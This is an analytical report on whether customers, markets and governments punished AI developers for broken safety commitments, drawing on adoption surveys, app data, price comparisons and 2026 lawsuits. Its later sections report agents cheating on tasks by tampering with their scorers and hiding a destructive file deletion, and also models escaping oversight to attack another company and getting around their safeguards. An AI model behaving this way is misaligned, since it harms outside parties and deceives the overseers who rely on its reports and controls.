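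That answer combines two very different concerns, though. A bank could have chosen it because it feared leaks of its customers' records or because it disapproved of how OpenAI treated its safety researchers, and the first concern was probably much more common. The four percentages are also too close together to rank with confidence. Menlo attributed part of the shift to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in June 2024 that was better than GPT-4. This explanation also fits the later figures, since by late 2025 Anthropic had 54 percent of the AI coding market and OpenAI had 21 percent.

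In *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 11 percent of the people building products on AI models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. They mostly chose models by performance and paid more for it. Much of OpenAI's lost share therefore probably came from new work going to Anthropic rather than existing work leaving OpenAI.

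Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) makes the penalty explanation harder to defend. OpenAI's share rose to 31 percent in a year when it released another model without its own card and its models hacked into other companies. Anthropic's share rose by 15 points in the year it withdrew its pause commitment. The survey reached only about 400 decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, so OpenAI's small gain could be chance. But if the penalty grew with each new lapse, OpenAI's share should have fallen again.

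### The Ramp figures

Each month, Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and bill-payment services, independently measures the share of its customers that paid each AI company any amount. Ramp doesn't seem to favour Anthropic. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, published reasons to be pessimistic about Anthropic alongside the data, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

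Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported that 35.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3 percent paid Anthropic. By April 2026 the figures were 32.3 and 34.4 percent. Anthropic had gained 20 points and OpenAI had lost only 3.5, so OpenAI's losses can't account for most of Anthropic's gain. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 16 percent of businesses paid both companies in January, twice as many as a year earlier.

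Ramp's later figures are higher for both companies. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) gives 39 percent for OpenAI and 41 percent for Anthropic in May. An increase of almost seven points for each company in one month is more likely to come from a change in the data than from new customers, so the spring and summer figures probably don't form one consistent series. OpenAI was stable in the later figures, at 40.6 percent in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

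The number of paying businesses can hold steady while revenue falls sharply. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If one of those businesses cut its OpenAI budget from $10 million to $10, Ramp would still count it as an OpenAI customer. Ramp's own customers also include a relatively large number of technology companies and few very large corporations.

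A third survey ranks the companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked businesses in August which system they mainly used to build and run AI agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33 percent chose OpenAI and 11 percent chose Anthropic. By these measures, OpenAI was far behind in spending on models, slightly behind in paying businesses and well ahead in agent platforms within the same few months. Someone could therefore use the figures selectively to argue either that customers had punished OpenAI or that they hadn't.

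### How growth hides a loss

Suppose a company's users double every year and a scandal drives away 5 percent of them overnight. The number of days (*t*) until the company is back to its old size is given by

0.95 × 2^(t/365) = 1

which makes *t* about 27 days. If the company publishes its user numbers every few months, the loss will never appear in them. The table repeats the calculation for larger losses and for revenue that triples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and again in 2025.

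| Sudden loss | Recovery time if the total doubles every year | Recovery time if the total triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 days | 17 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 35 days |
| 20% | 118 days | 74 days |

After 27 days, the company is back to its size before the scandal, but it has not really recovered, because without the scandal it would have kept growing from a higher level. If growth continues at the same rate, it will stay 5 percent smaller than it could have been for as long as those users stay away. If OpenAI had lost 5 percent of its users this way in 2024, then without that loss it would have had about 1.26 billion weekly users in October 2026 instead of 1.2 billion, a difference of more than 60 million people.

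OpenAI's user counts are too coarse to show a loss of a few percent. The company announced 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 300 million that December. A 5 percent loss in between would have been 10 to 15 million people, but OpenAI chose when to announce its totals and did so in steps of 100 million.

### What else changed at the same time

Measuring how OpenAI's broken promises affected its business requires comparing it with an otherwise identical company that kept them. Nobody can observe that second company, so a researcher has to estimate how it would have done and account for several other things that affected OpenAI's sales over the same period.

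New models are the most obvious alternative explanation for changes in OpenAI's sales. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Sutskever announced his resignation in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet five weeks later, so either model could account for any change that summer. The same problem arises in February 2026. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* put the fall in OpenAI's adoption that month at 1.5 percent, then the largest one-month fall Ramp had recorded for any AI model company. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safeguards critics disputed, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which helped to start a boom in AI agents. OpenAI's adoption fell again in April, after some users organised a boycott in March over a different dispute, but by then the boom was well under way.

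The Straits Times attributed OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter of 2026 partly to aggressive price cuts. A company that had lost customers' trust might have to cut prices to keep them, and rising sales would then hide the loss of its price premium. But OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to cut prices, since its competitors were selling similar models.

Friar said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud service Azure had also limited its distribution, and that she had learned from Anthropic's success the value of selling through other cloud companies, 杨 reported. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of the revenue from some of its partners. Anthropic's $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI's $10 billion are therefore not directly comparable.

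Finally, OpenAI may have had more demand than it could meet. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* quotes Friar as writing that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute". OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and each year it earned about $10 billion per gigawatt. If customers were waiting for that capacity, someone else took the place of anyone who left over safety, and revenue stayed the same. OpenAI would then lose money only if having fewer customers waiting forced it to lower its prices. The steady ratio doesn't prove that customers were waiting, because a company that bought just enough capacity to meet demand could show the same ratio.

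### What the late-2026 slowdown adds

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, about 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarised. The report attributed this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. Forlini also described growing competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9 percent of spending on model access, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. OpenAI had cut the target for its unfinished funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

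GPT-6.2 can't be the whole explanation, since revenue had already been flat for several weeks when it came out. But the early testers complained about how the model worked, not about OpenAI's safety record. One of them "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Kharazian, whom Сизов quotes, similarly attributed Anthropic's weaker summer to Fable 5's high price and a requirement that Anthropic keep its users' data for 30 days. In both cases customers seem to have reacted to something that affected their own work or data, as the brand-bond theory predicts.

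The slowdown also shows that a serious loss of demand can become visible at OpenAI even while the company grows. It became visible because OpenAI had recorded how much it expected to earn and someone leaked the figure. An internal forecast from April 2024, the month before Sutskever and Leike resigned, would be much better evidence of what the departures cost OpenAI than any published figure. If business sales had then fallen 5 percent short of that forecast, there would at least be a loss to explain.

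### What a credible comparison would need

Without such a forecast, a researcher could compare OpenAI with its rivals before and after a lapse. Suppose OpenAI's sales to businesses grew by 40 percent in the six months after the lapse and its rivals' sales grew by 60 percent, a gap of 20 points. If the gap had already been 15 points in the six months before, only the other 5 points would need a new explanation. The earlier gap matters because Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI before the 2024 resignations.

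However, Google and Anthropic are poor comparisons because they had lapses of their own, for which customers may have punished them too.

Businesses that already pay for both OpenAI and Anthropic would provide better evidence. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching "minimal". A researcher with access to these businesses' monthly payments could test whether the share going to OpenAI fell in the weeks after a lapse. The test would work best for an unexpected lapse in a month without an important new model, though such months are now rare. A fall would be more convincing evidence if it were largest among businesses that had asked about safety before they signed. Ramp has payment records that could support the payment test, but only OpenAI and its customers have the contracts needed for the safety comparison.

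The published figures already rule out a very large and lasting loss. If the lapses had permanently halved OpenAI's revenue, then without them the company would have made $40 billion in 2025, twenty times its 2023 revenue, with less than ten times the computing capacity, which is very hard to believe. Investors who thought the company was being ruined are also unlikely to have raised its valuation from $80 billion to $852 billion in two years.

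A 10 percent loss of revenue is compatible with the table. Without it, OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026 would have been about $56 billion instead of $50 billion, and neither figure would have surprised anyone outside the company. Six billion dollars a year would pay for a great deal of safety testing, so a penalty of this size could be large enough to make OpenAI keep its promises. But it would influence only managers who knew about it or feared it. Managers can see who cancels and ask why, but like everyone else, they have difficulty separating customers who left over safety from those who wanted a better coding tool.

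## Whether a reputation for safety earns higher prices or more customers

A developer's reputation for safety can act as a bond behind its safety commitments only if customers pay more or buy more because of it. If they would pay the same and buy as much whatever the developer's safety record, it has no premium to lose by breaking a commitment, however valuable the company is.

The bond can come from extra customers as well as from higher prices. Suppose two developers both charge $20 a month for a service that costs them $15, and one has 10 million more subscribers because people consider it safer. Those subscribers bring in $50 million of profit a month, or $600 million a year, which is worth $6 billion at 10 percent interest. The developer could lose all of that if it lost its reputation for safety.

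Buyers who say they want a safe model may have different things in mind. Some want reliability in their own use, meaning that the model follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't leak their files. Others may want the developer to protect outsiders, for example by testing whether the model could help a terrorist. Both are separate from capability, such as writing better code, but salespeople often promote all three together. The difference between reliability and protecting outsiders matters because a bank that pays extra for reliability has no reason to leave when the developer drops a promise to pause.

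Anthropic is the best company for testing whether a reputation for safety earns higher prices or more customers. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, it has promoted itself as the careful developer ever since, and it sells mainly to businesses.

### Anthropic's list prices

Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text three or four characters long, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), written for PitchBook, a company that sells research to investors, compared list prices on 17 July 2026. The last column gives the cost of one attempt at a typical business task, in which the model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000.

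| Model | Developer | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.13 |
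| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 | $0.13 |

The developers' top prices roughly follow their grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades and the highest prices, and Google came third on both. But prices also vary widely within a single company. OpenAI charged five times as much for Sol as for Luna, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Mythos 5 as for Opus 4.8. Each company has only one safety record, so these differences must mostly reflect capability. OpenAI also charged slightly more for Sol than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, even though OpenAI had the lower safety grade.

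Whether a high price includes a premium depends on costs. Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 to run for every million tokens it writes. At $7, Anthropic would keep 72 percent of Opus's price and OpenAI 77 percent of Sol's, before paying for research and training. Meta would lose money on every sale, which Rolfes thinks it can afford because advertising pays for its AI. These figures are rough because they assume that every model costs the same to run, but Anthropic and OpenAI probably earn enough per sale that losing customers would hurt them.

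The best candidate for a brand premium is Fable 5, a more expensive Anthropic model that Rolfes did not include. 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Fable 5 on an index of general ability and estimated that Sol cost less than half as much per token. If the two models were equally good, customers who chose Fable 5 were paying the extra for something other than capability. But an index that averages many skills can hide a large advantage in one of them, such as programming. Some customers also balked at the price, and Ramp's economist attributed Anthropic's weaker summer partly to it.

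### PitchBook's case for paying more

Rolfes argues that Anthropic's expensive tokens are cheap once failures are counted. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and an employee has to deal with each failure. Rolfes puts the cost of a failure at $17, about ten minutes of the employee's time, which gives

cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + 17 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

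| Model | Success rate Rolfes assumes | Cost per completed task | Cost if every model succeeded 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | $2.56 | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | $2.62 | $2.18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 75% | $5.83 | $2.03 |

The conclusion depends on success rates that Rolfes assumed rather than measured. In the last column, where every model succeeds equally often, Opus is the most expensive of the three. Rolfes acknowledges that the comparison with Gemini is close and that Google would win if it matched Anthropic's reliability.

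But even if Opus succeeded only five percentage points more often than Muse Spark, its higher price would be worth paying whenever a failure cost more than about $8. A bank that could send a wrong answer to a regulator risks losing far more than that.

This would be a real premium, and Anthropic would lose it if Claude became careless with customers' work. But the formula leaves out effects on people outside the transaction, so a model that helped a terrorist would have the same cost per completed task as one that refused. Rolfes also expects that consumers, who use a free version or pay a flat subscription of about $20 a month, "will not pay for quality they cannot perceive". Few subscribers could tell whether a company had skipped testing its model for weapons risks.

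### What business buyers say they value

*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) calls safety a persuasive selling point for large customers and quotes Anthropic executive Dario Amodei as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Amodei has an obvious interest in that being true. Better evidence comes from Salesforce, a business software company that says its customers in finance and health care pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Salesforce is a partner of Anthropic, so it isn't neutral either, but it was describing pressure from its own customers.

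Several of the other customers Kahn describes chose Claude for its performance. The design software company Figma picked it for one product because it wrote better code, and kept using OpenAI and Google models elsewhere. Microsoft began using Claude for spreadsheets and presentations because it handled them better than OpenAI's models, even though Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and so had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's models. IBM used Claude in a programming tool, but an IBM executive said that relying on Claude alone would probably have made the tool too expensive.

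Some safeguards benefit both customers and outsiders. A shop that uses Claude for customer service chat does not want it to give out bioweapon instructions, if only because of the bad publicity. But the shop has much less reason to care whether Anthropic would halt training at some future danger threshold.

A survey of business and IT managers by the polling company Morning Consult is the closest thing to independent evidence on how buyers see Anthropic. Pink, in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, reports which of eight AI brands the managers associated with 18 reasons for buying. A positive score means they linked a brand with a reason more than the brand's fame would predict. Anthropic scored +6 among business managers for "audit-ready governance", while Google and OpenAI scored negatively for governance.

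Yet Anthropic scored only +1 among IT managers and −1 among business managers on "trustworthy AI", the most important of the 18 reasons. On measurable value it scored −5 and −7. Managers therefore associated Anthropic with orderly controls but not especially with trust, and they were less likely than expected to associate it with measurable results. About half had never used its products. Morning Consult sells brand research, so it has an interest in recommending that Anthropic build up its brand, although the weak scores do not flatter a potential client. The survey is also undated, and Anthropic's position changed very quickly in 2026.

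A choice experiment could measure what buyers would pay for a better safety record, which associations can't show. Researchers would show buyers pairs of AI models that differed in price, coding ability, error rate and safety record, and ask them to choose. Suppose half of them picked a $24 monthly subscription from a developer that had kept all its safety promises over an identical $20 one from a developer that had broken some. The typical buyer would then value the better record at about $4 a month. The researchers could also vary whether the promises protected users or strangers, and estimate what buyers would pay for each. They would need to use real purchases, because people find it easy to be generous to strangers in a questionnaire. Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from an occasion when millions of people had a reason to compare two developers' principles.

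### The boycott of ChatGPT

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. People on social media called for a boycott named QuitGPT, and by Saturday Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) valued OpenAI's contract at $200 million.

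*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. In the United States, 295 percent more people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday than on Friday. Over the four days to 3 March, deletions averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, doubling in two days.

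Much of Friday's 37 percent rise probably came before OpenAI announced its deal, in reaction to Anthropic's refusal. Claude was already climbing before the break with the Pentagon, from 124th in Apple's app store on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew 9 percent a day over the same two days, compared with its usual 2 percent, so part of Claude's rise may have come from a general increase in interest.

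The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller than the rise in deletions suggests. Its daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but people use it less at weekends, and Lee puts the fall from the previous week at 2 percent. Worldwide, its daily users grew 3 percent from Sunday to Monday 2 March, though the usual rise after a weekend means this doesn't prove that the boycott had failed. Claude's daily users grew 10 percent the same day, from a mobile audience one sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. If daily users were in the same proportion, ChatGPT gained 18 times as many users that day as Claude did.

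Customers can influence a company without costing it much money if its managers fear that worse will follow. *The Algorithmic Bridge*, a newsletter on AI, called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business", but OpenAI's managers took it more seriously. By Monday, Altman was conceding that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and promising to work out technical safeguards with the Pentagon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

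### Three and six months later

The app research company Apptopia tracks how many Americans open each chatbot's mobile app on an average day. Its monthly briefs, beginning with *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for March, give each app's share of the total.

| Month in 2026 | Claude's share of daily US users | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
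| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| May | about 17% | – |
| July | 16.6% | – |
| August | 14.4% | – |

Claude's gain was large and lasted well beyond the protest. Its daily users rose 167 percent in March, which Apptopia's head of research described as "a step function, not a trend line". By August the surge was over, and Apptopia put Claude's daily users 12.4 percent below their June peak and its downloads 57 percent below their March high. Claude's share has also fallen since May, partly because Apptopia added Meta AI to the comparison in the summer. Without Meta AI, Claude's share would have been about 17.5 percent in August, much the same as in May.

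A lasting loss at ChatGPT is much harder to find. Its share fell by about 3.3 points between January and February, before the boycott, by about the same amount between February and March, and by less than one point in April. ChatGPT had been losing share since the previous August, mostly to Gemini, and the boycott didn't obviously speed this up.

Apptopia found that 65.8 percent of Claude's app users also used the ChatGPT app in May, up from 58.3 percent in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. The remaining third could include many people who had quit ChatGPT in protest, along with people who had never used it. But Apptopia also found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next month. In the three other pairs of apps it studied, people who tried a rival then spent more time in their old app.

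People can easily credit the boycott with too much. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* linked QuitGPT to a record low in ChatGPT's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites. But it named Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot as the rivals gaining, and those would be odd choices for people protesting in support of Anthropic.

Claude's mobile revenue grew even faster than its audience. 凤凰网 reported estimates that customers spent $7.5 million through Claude's mobile apps in January and $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 28 percent over the same months, to $312.2 million, so OpenAI was selling more to consumers than before the boycott.

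Claude also earned more per US mobile user in May, $2.76 compared with $1.74 for ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*. The difference probably doesn't reflect a premium price. Anthropic's paid plans start at $20 a month and 13 percent of Claude's users pay, which works out to $2.60 per user, nearly all of the $2.76. Claude's subscribers were therefore mostly paying the same $20 that OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus. Anthropic earned more per user because it offered no cheaper plan and attracted fewer casual users.

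### What consumers were reacting to

The boycott is evidence that some consumers respond to a developer's principles. Autonomous weapons would mostly harm people who have never paid for ChatGPT, so the reaction fits poorly with a strict version of the theory in which customers care only about themselves. However, mass surveillance inside the United States could have affected the American users who deleted the app. Many of them also had political motives. Axios found people citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump, who had just attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company".

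The protesters also objected to OpenAI's Pentagon deal itself, not to a missed safety commitment; Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. They could follow the story without reading a safety framework, because two companies had given the same customer opposite answers on the same day. Switching between the companies' apps was free and took a few minutes. A system card published three weeks late doesn't give customers such a simple story or an obvious alternative.

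Anthropic's refusal was also visibly expensive, a feature Klein and Leffler look for in advertising. A company that publicly gives up a government contract is more believable than one that only describes its values. Most safety work also costs money, but customers never see the expense.

Anthropic's new policy, which dropped its old pause commitment, took effect on Tuesday 24 February, three days before the company's break with the Pentagon. Claude's share of US users then more than doubled in a month. Consumers who chose an app for its maker's principles either didn't know that Anthropic had just weakened its best-known promise or didn't think it mattered much next to the Pentagon dispute.

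The coincidence also prevents a clean measurement, because so many new arrivals would have hidden a small loss of users over the policy change.

The app figures suggest that a reputation for safety can bring in customers, and so that Anthropic has something to lose. It is less clear what would make those customers leave. Those who came because Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon might leave if it gave in, but they have given no sign that they would leave over a revised threshold for automated AI research.

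### Cheating rates and sales

Until recently, buyers who cared about safety had few independent figures to compare. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark, described in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

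*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for most of the models in the table, and Gray Swan's site gives the rest.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
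| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences near the top mean little. Gray Swan also has ties to OpenAI, which came first. Its cofounder Zico Kolter chairs the safety and security committee at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, and the startup sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data, which makes favouritism easier to detect. But it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can't fully repeat its work.

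Companies whose models cheat less do not consistently do better commercially. Some evidence does suggest that the market rewards honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the most to businesses and have the seven models that cheat least, while Grok, near the bottom of the honesty ranking, lost 28.2 percent of its daily US users between April and June. But GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, and the GPT-6.2 models were a commercial disappointment. Anthropic's models cheated about five times as often as Astra, yet its share of business spending on models was well above OpenAI's. Google, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, had 662 million monthly Gemini users in June, compared with Claude's 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by The American Bazaar.

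None of these customers could have used the tracker when they chose, because Gray Swan didn't publish it until December. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured cheating earlier in 2026, using an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, but warned that the monitor may have missed some cases. Businesses can also notice cheating, at least when it spoils their work. Any link between low cheating and high sales before December would have to come from that experience, or from wealthier companies being able to afford both capable models and more careful training.

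Cheating mainly harms the buyer, who pays for work the agent hasn't done. If sales begin to follow the cheating rates, that will be more evidence that businesses pay for reliability. The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are a better way to find out whether businesses also pay to protect other people. Attackers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards in 2.9 percent of single attempts and past Gemini 4 Neon's in 6.2 percent. A researcher could now check whether a developer that lowers this figure, without improving its model in other ways, can charge more or gain customers.

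## What governments did when promises lapsed

Governments don't need new laws to punish a developer on behalf of people who have never bought anything from it. They can question the company in public, sue it for misleading people or stop buying from it. By December 2026 they had done all three to AI developers, but seldom over a broken safety commitment.

### The British letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

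On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, five months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. TIME counted 60 signatories, while *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published by the campaign's organiser, PauseAI, lists 63. The signatories accused the company of violating its international safety pledges and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated such commitments as optional.

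Google told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release on 25 March. Fortune's reporters had asked about this in April and received no answer, so it was the publicity around the letter that led Google to give part of the explanation it had promised in Seoul. By Google's account, the institute could not have warned it about a flaw before the public had the model, although the Seoul text doesn't require companies to give governments early access.

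Google lost no money, contracts or freedom to operate because of the letter. The parliamentarians who signed it did not speak for the government and had no power to fine anyone. The five American senators who asked OpenAI about its compute pledge got a reply but imposed no penalty either.

There is no public record that Britain or South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, or France, which hosted the next one, opened an inquiry into a late card or a missing framework. The White House doesn't appear to have opened one into the 2023 commitments. Those agreements assigned nobody to check compliance, and the president who negotiated the American one left office in January 2025. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that his successor, Donald Trump, mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

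### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer-protection law gives governments their strongest existing power over voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against unfair and deceptive practices, and the American states have similar laws. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that would affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

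This approach has worked for privacy. When a company breaks its published privacy policy, the FTC treats the policy as a false statement. Facebook settled such a case in 2011. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to resolve FTC allegations that it had broken the terms of that settlement.

An FTC lawyer could try the same argument on a safety commitment, but the best-known lapses would make difficult cases.

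| Lapse | Was the promise specific? | Would it affect buyers' choices? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | It had a number but no yearly minimum | Hardly | OpenAI arguably has until July 2027 |
| Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | It had no deadline | For some businesses | Google did publish a card |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Partly | Hardly | Anthropic withdrew it openly |
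| xAI's 50 percent limit on lying | Yes | Probably | xAI published the score that broke the limit |

The xAI case looks the most promising, because the limit was a number and honesty matters to anyone relying on the model's answers. xAI could reply that it misled nobody because it disclosed the score. But a customer who had read only the framework would have had the wrong idea about the product.

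Deception law requires that a statement be material, which is very close to the brand bond's condition that customers relied on the promise. The law therefore tends to fail where the bond fails, on promises that protect strangers. The FTC's power over unfair practices has a similar limit because it requires substantial injury to consumers.

The penalties are also slow. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Eight years passed between Facebook's settlement and its $5 billion payment, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

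Unlike customers, the FTC can demand internal documents. In an earlier investigation, it told OpenAI to hand over its public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, and its disclosures about their risks, according to the law firm FKKS. With similar powers, an investigator could find out how many chips the Superalignment team received or whether a developer had finished its tests before a release.

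### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC began a new investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. These details come from a person familiar with the investigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing material suggests the FTC wants to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. But it acted after unreleased models had hacked websites, not after a company failed to publish a system card.

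Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. So far, the only certain effects were lawyers' fees and the use of managers' time.

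The states went further and sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. The state's lawyers quote OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents, and advertisements that don't mention the chatbot's mistakes. They also cite the *New Yorker* investigation that contained the low estimate of the Superalignment team's compute, but use it to attack Altman's honesty in general.

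On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, and many claims that resembled those in recently settled cases against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Texas sued on 23 October, asking for up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert with the power to approve or reject new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The Texas attorney general was in a close Senate race at the time, which may help explain the publicity, though it doesn't make the claims wrong.

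These cases fit the brand-bond theory's distinction between customers and strangers quite well. The states are suing mainly on behalf of ChatGPT's users and their children, whom consumer law clearly covers.

California's case, by contrast, concerns the attack on another company, Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026), the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If so, OpenAI made a false statement about a safeguard that protects outsiders. California also relies on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community whether or not its members bought anything.

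This is the closest any government has come to penalising a developer for a broken safety assurance, and it happened only after a cyberattack that lasted about two and a half days. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, California would probably never have learned how closely the company was monitoring them.

None of the state suits had led to a reported penalty by the end of November, but OpenAI may already have lost some freedom to operate. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI said it paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. The filing may not have caused the pause, because one of those models had also just got around its safeguards.

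### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. They are private organisations, but they are suing under a law that the state of California also uses.

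That law, the Unfair Competition Law, bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff borrow a breach of some other law and turn it into an unfair-competition claim. The nonprofits name five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI as capable as humans, or more so;
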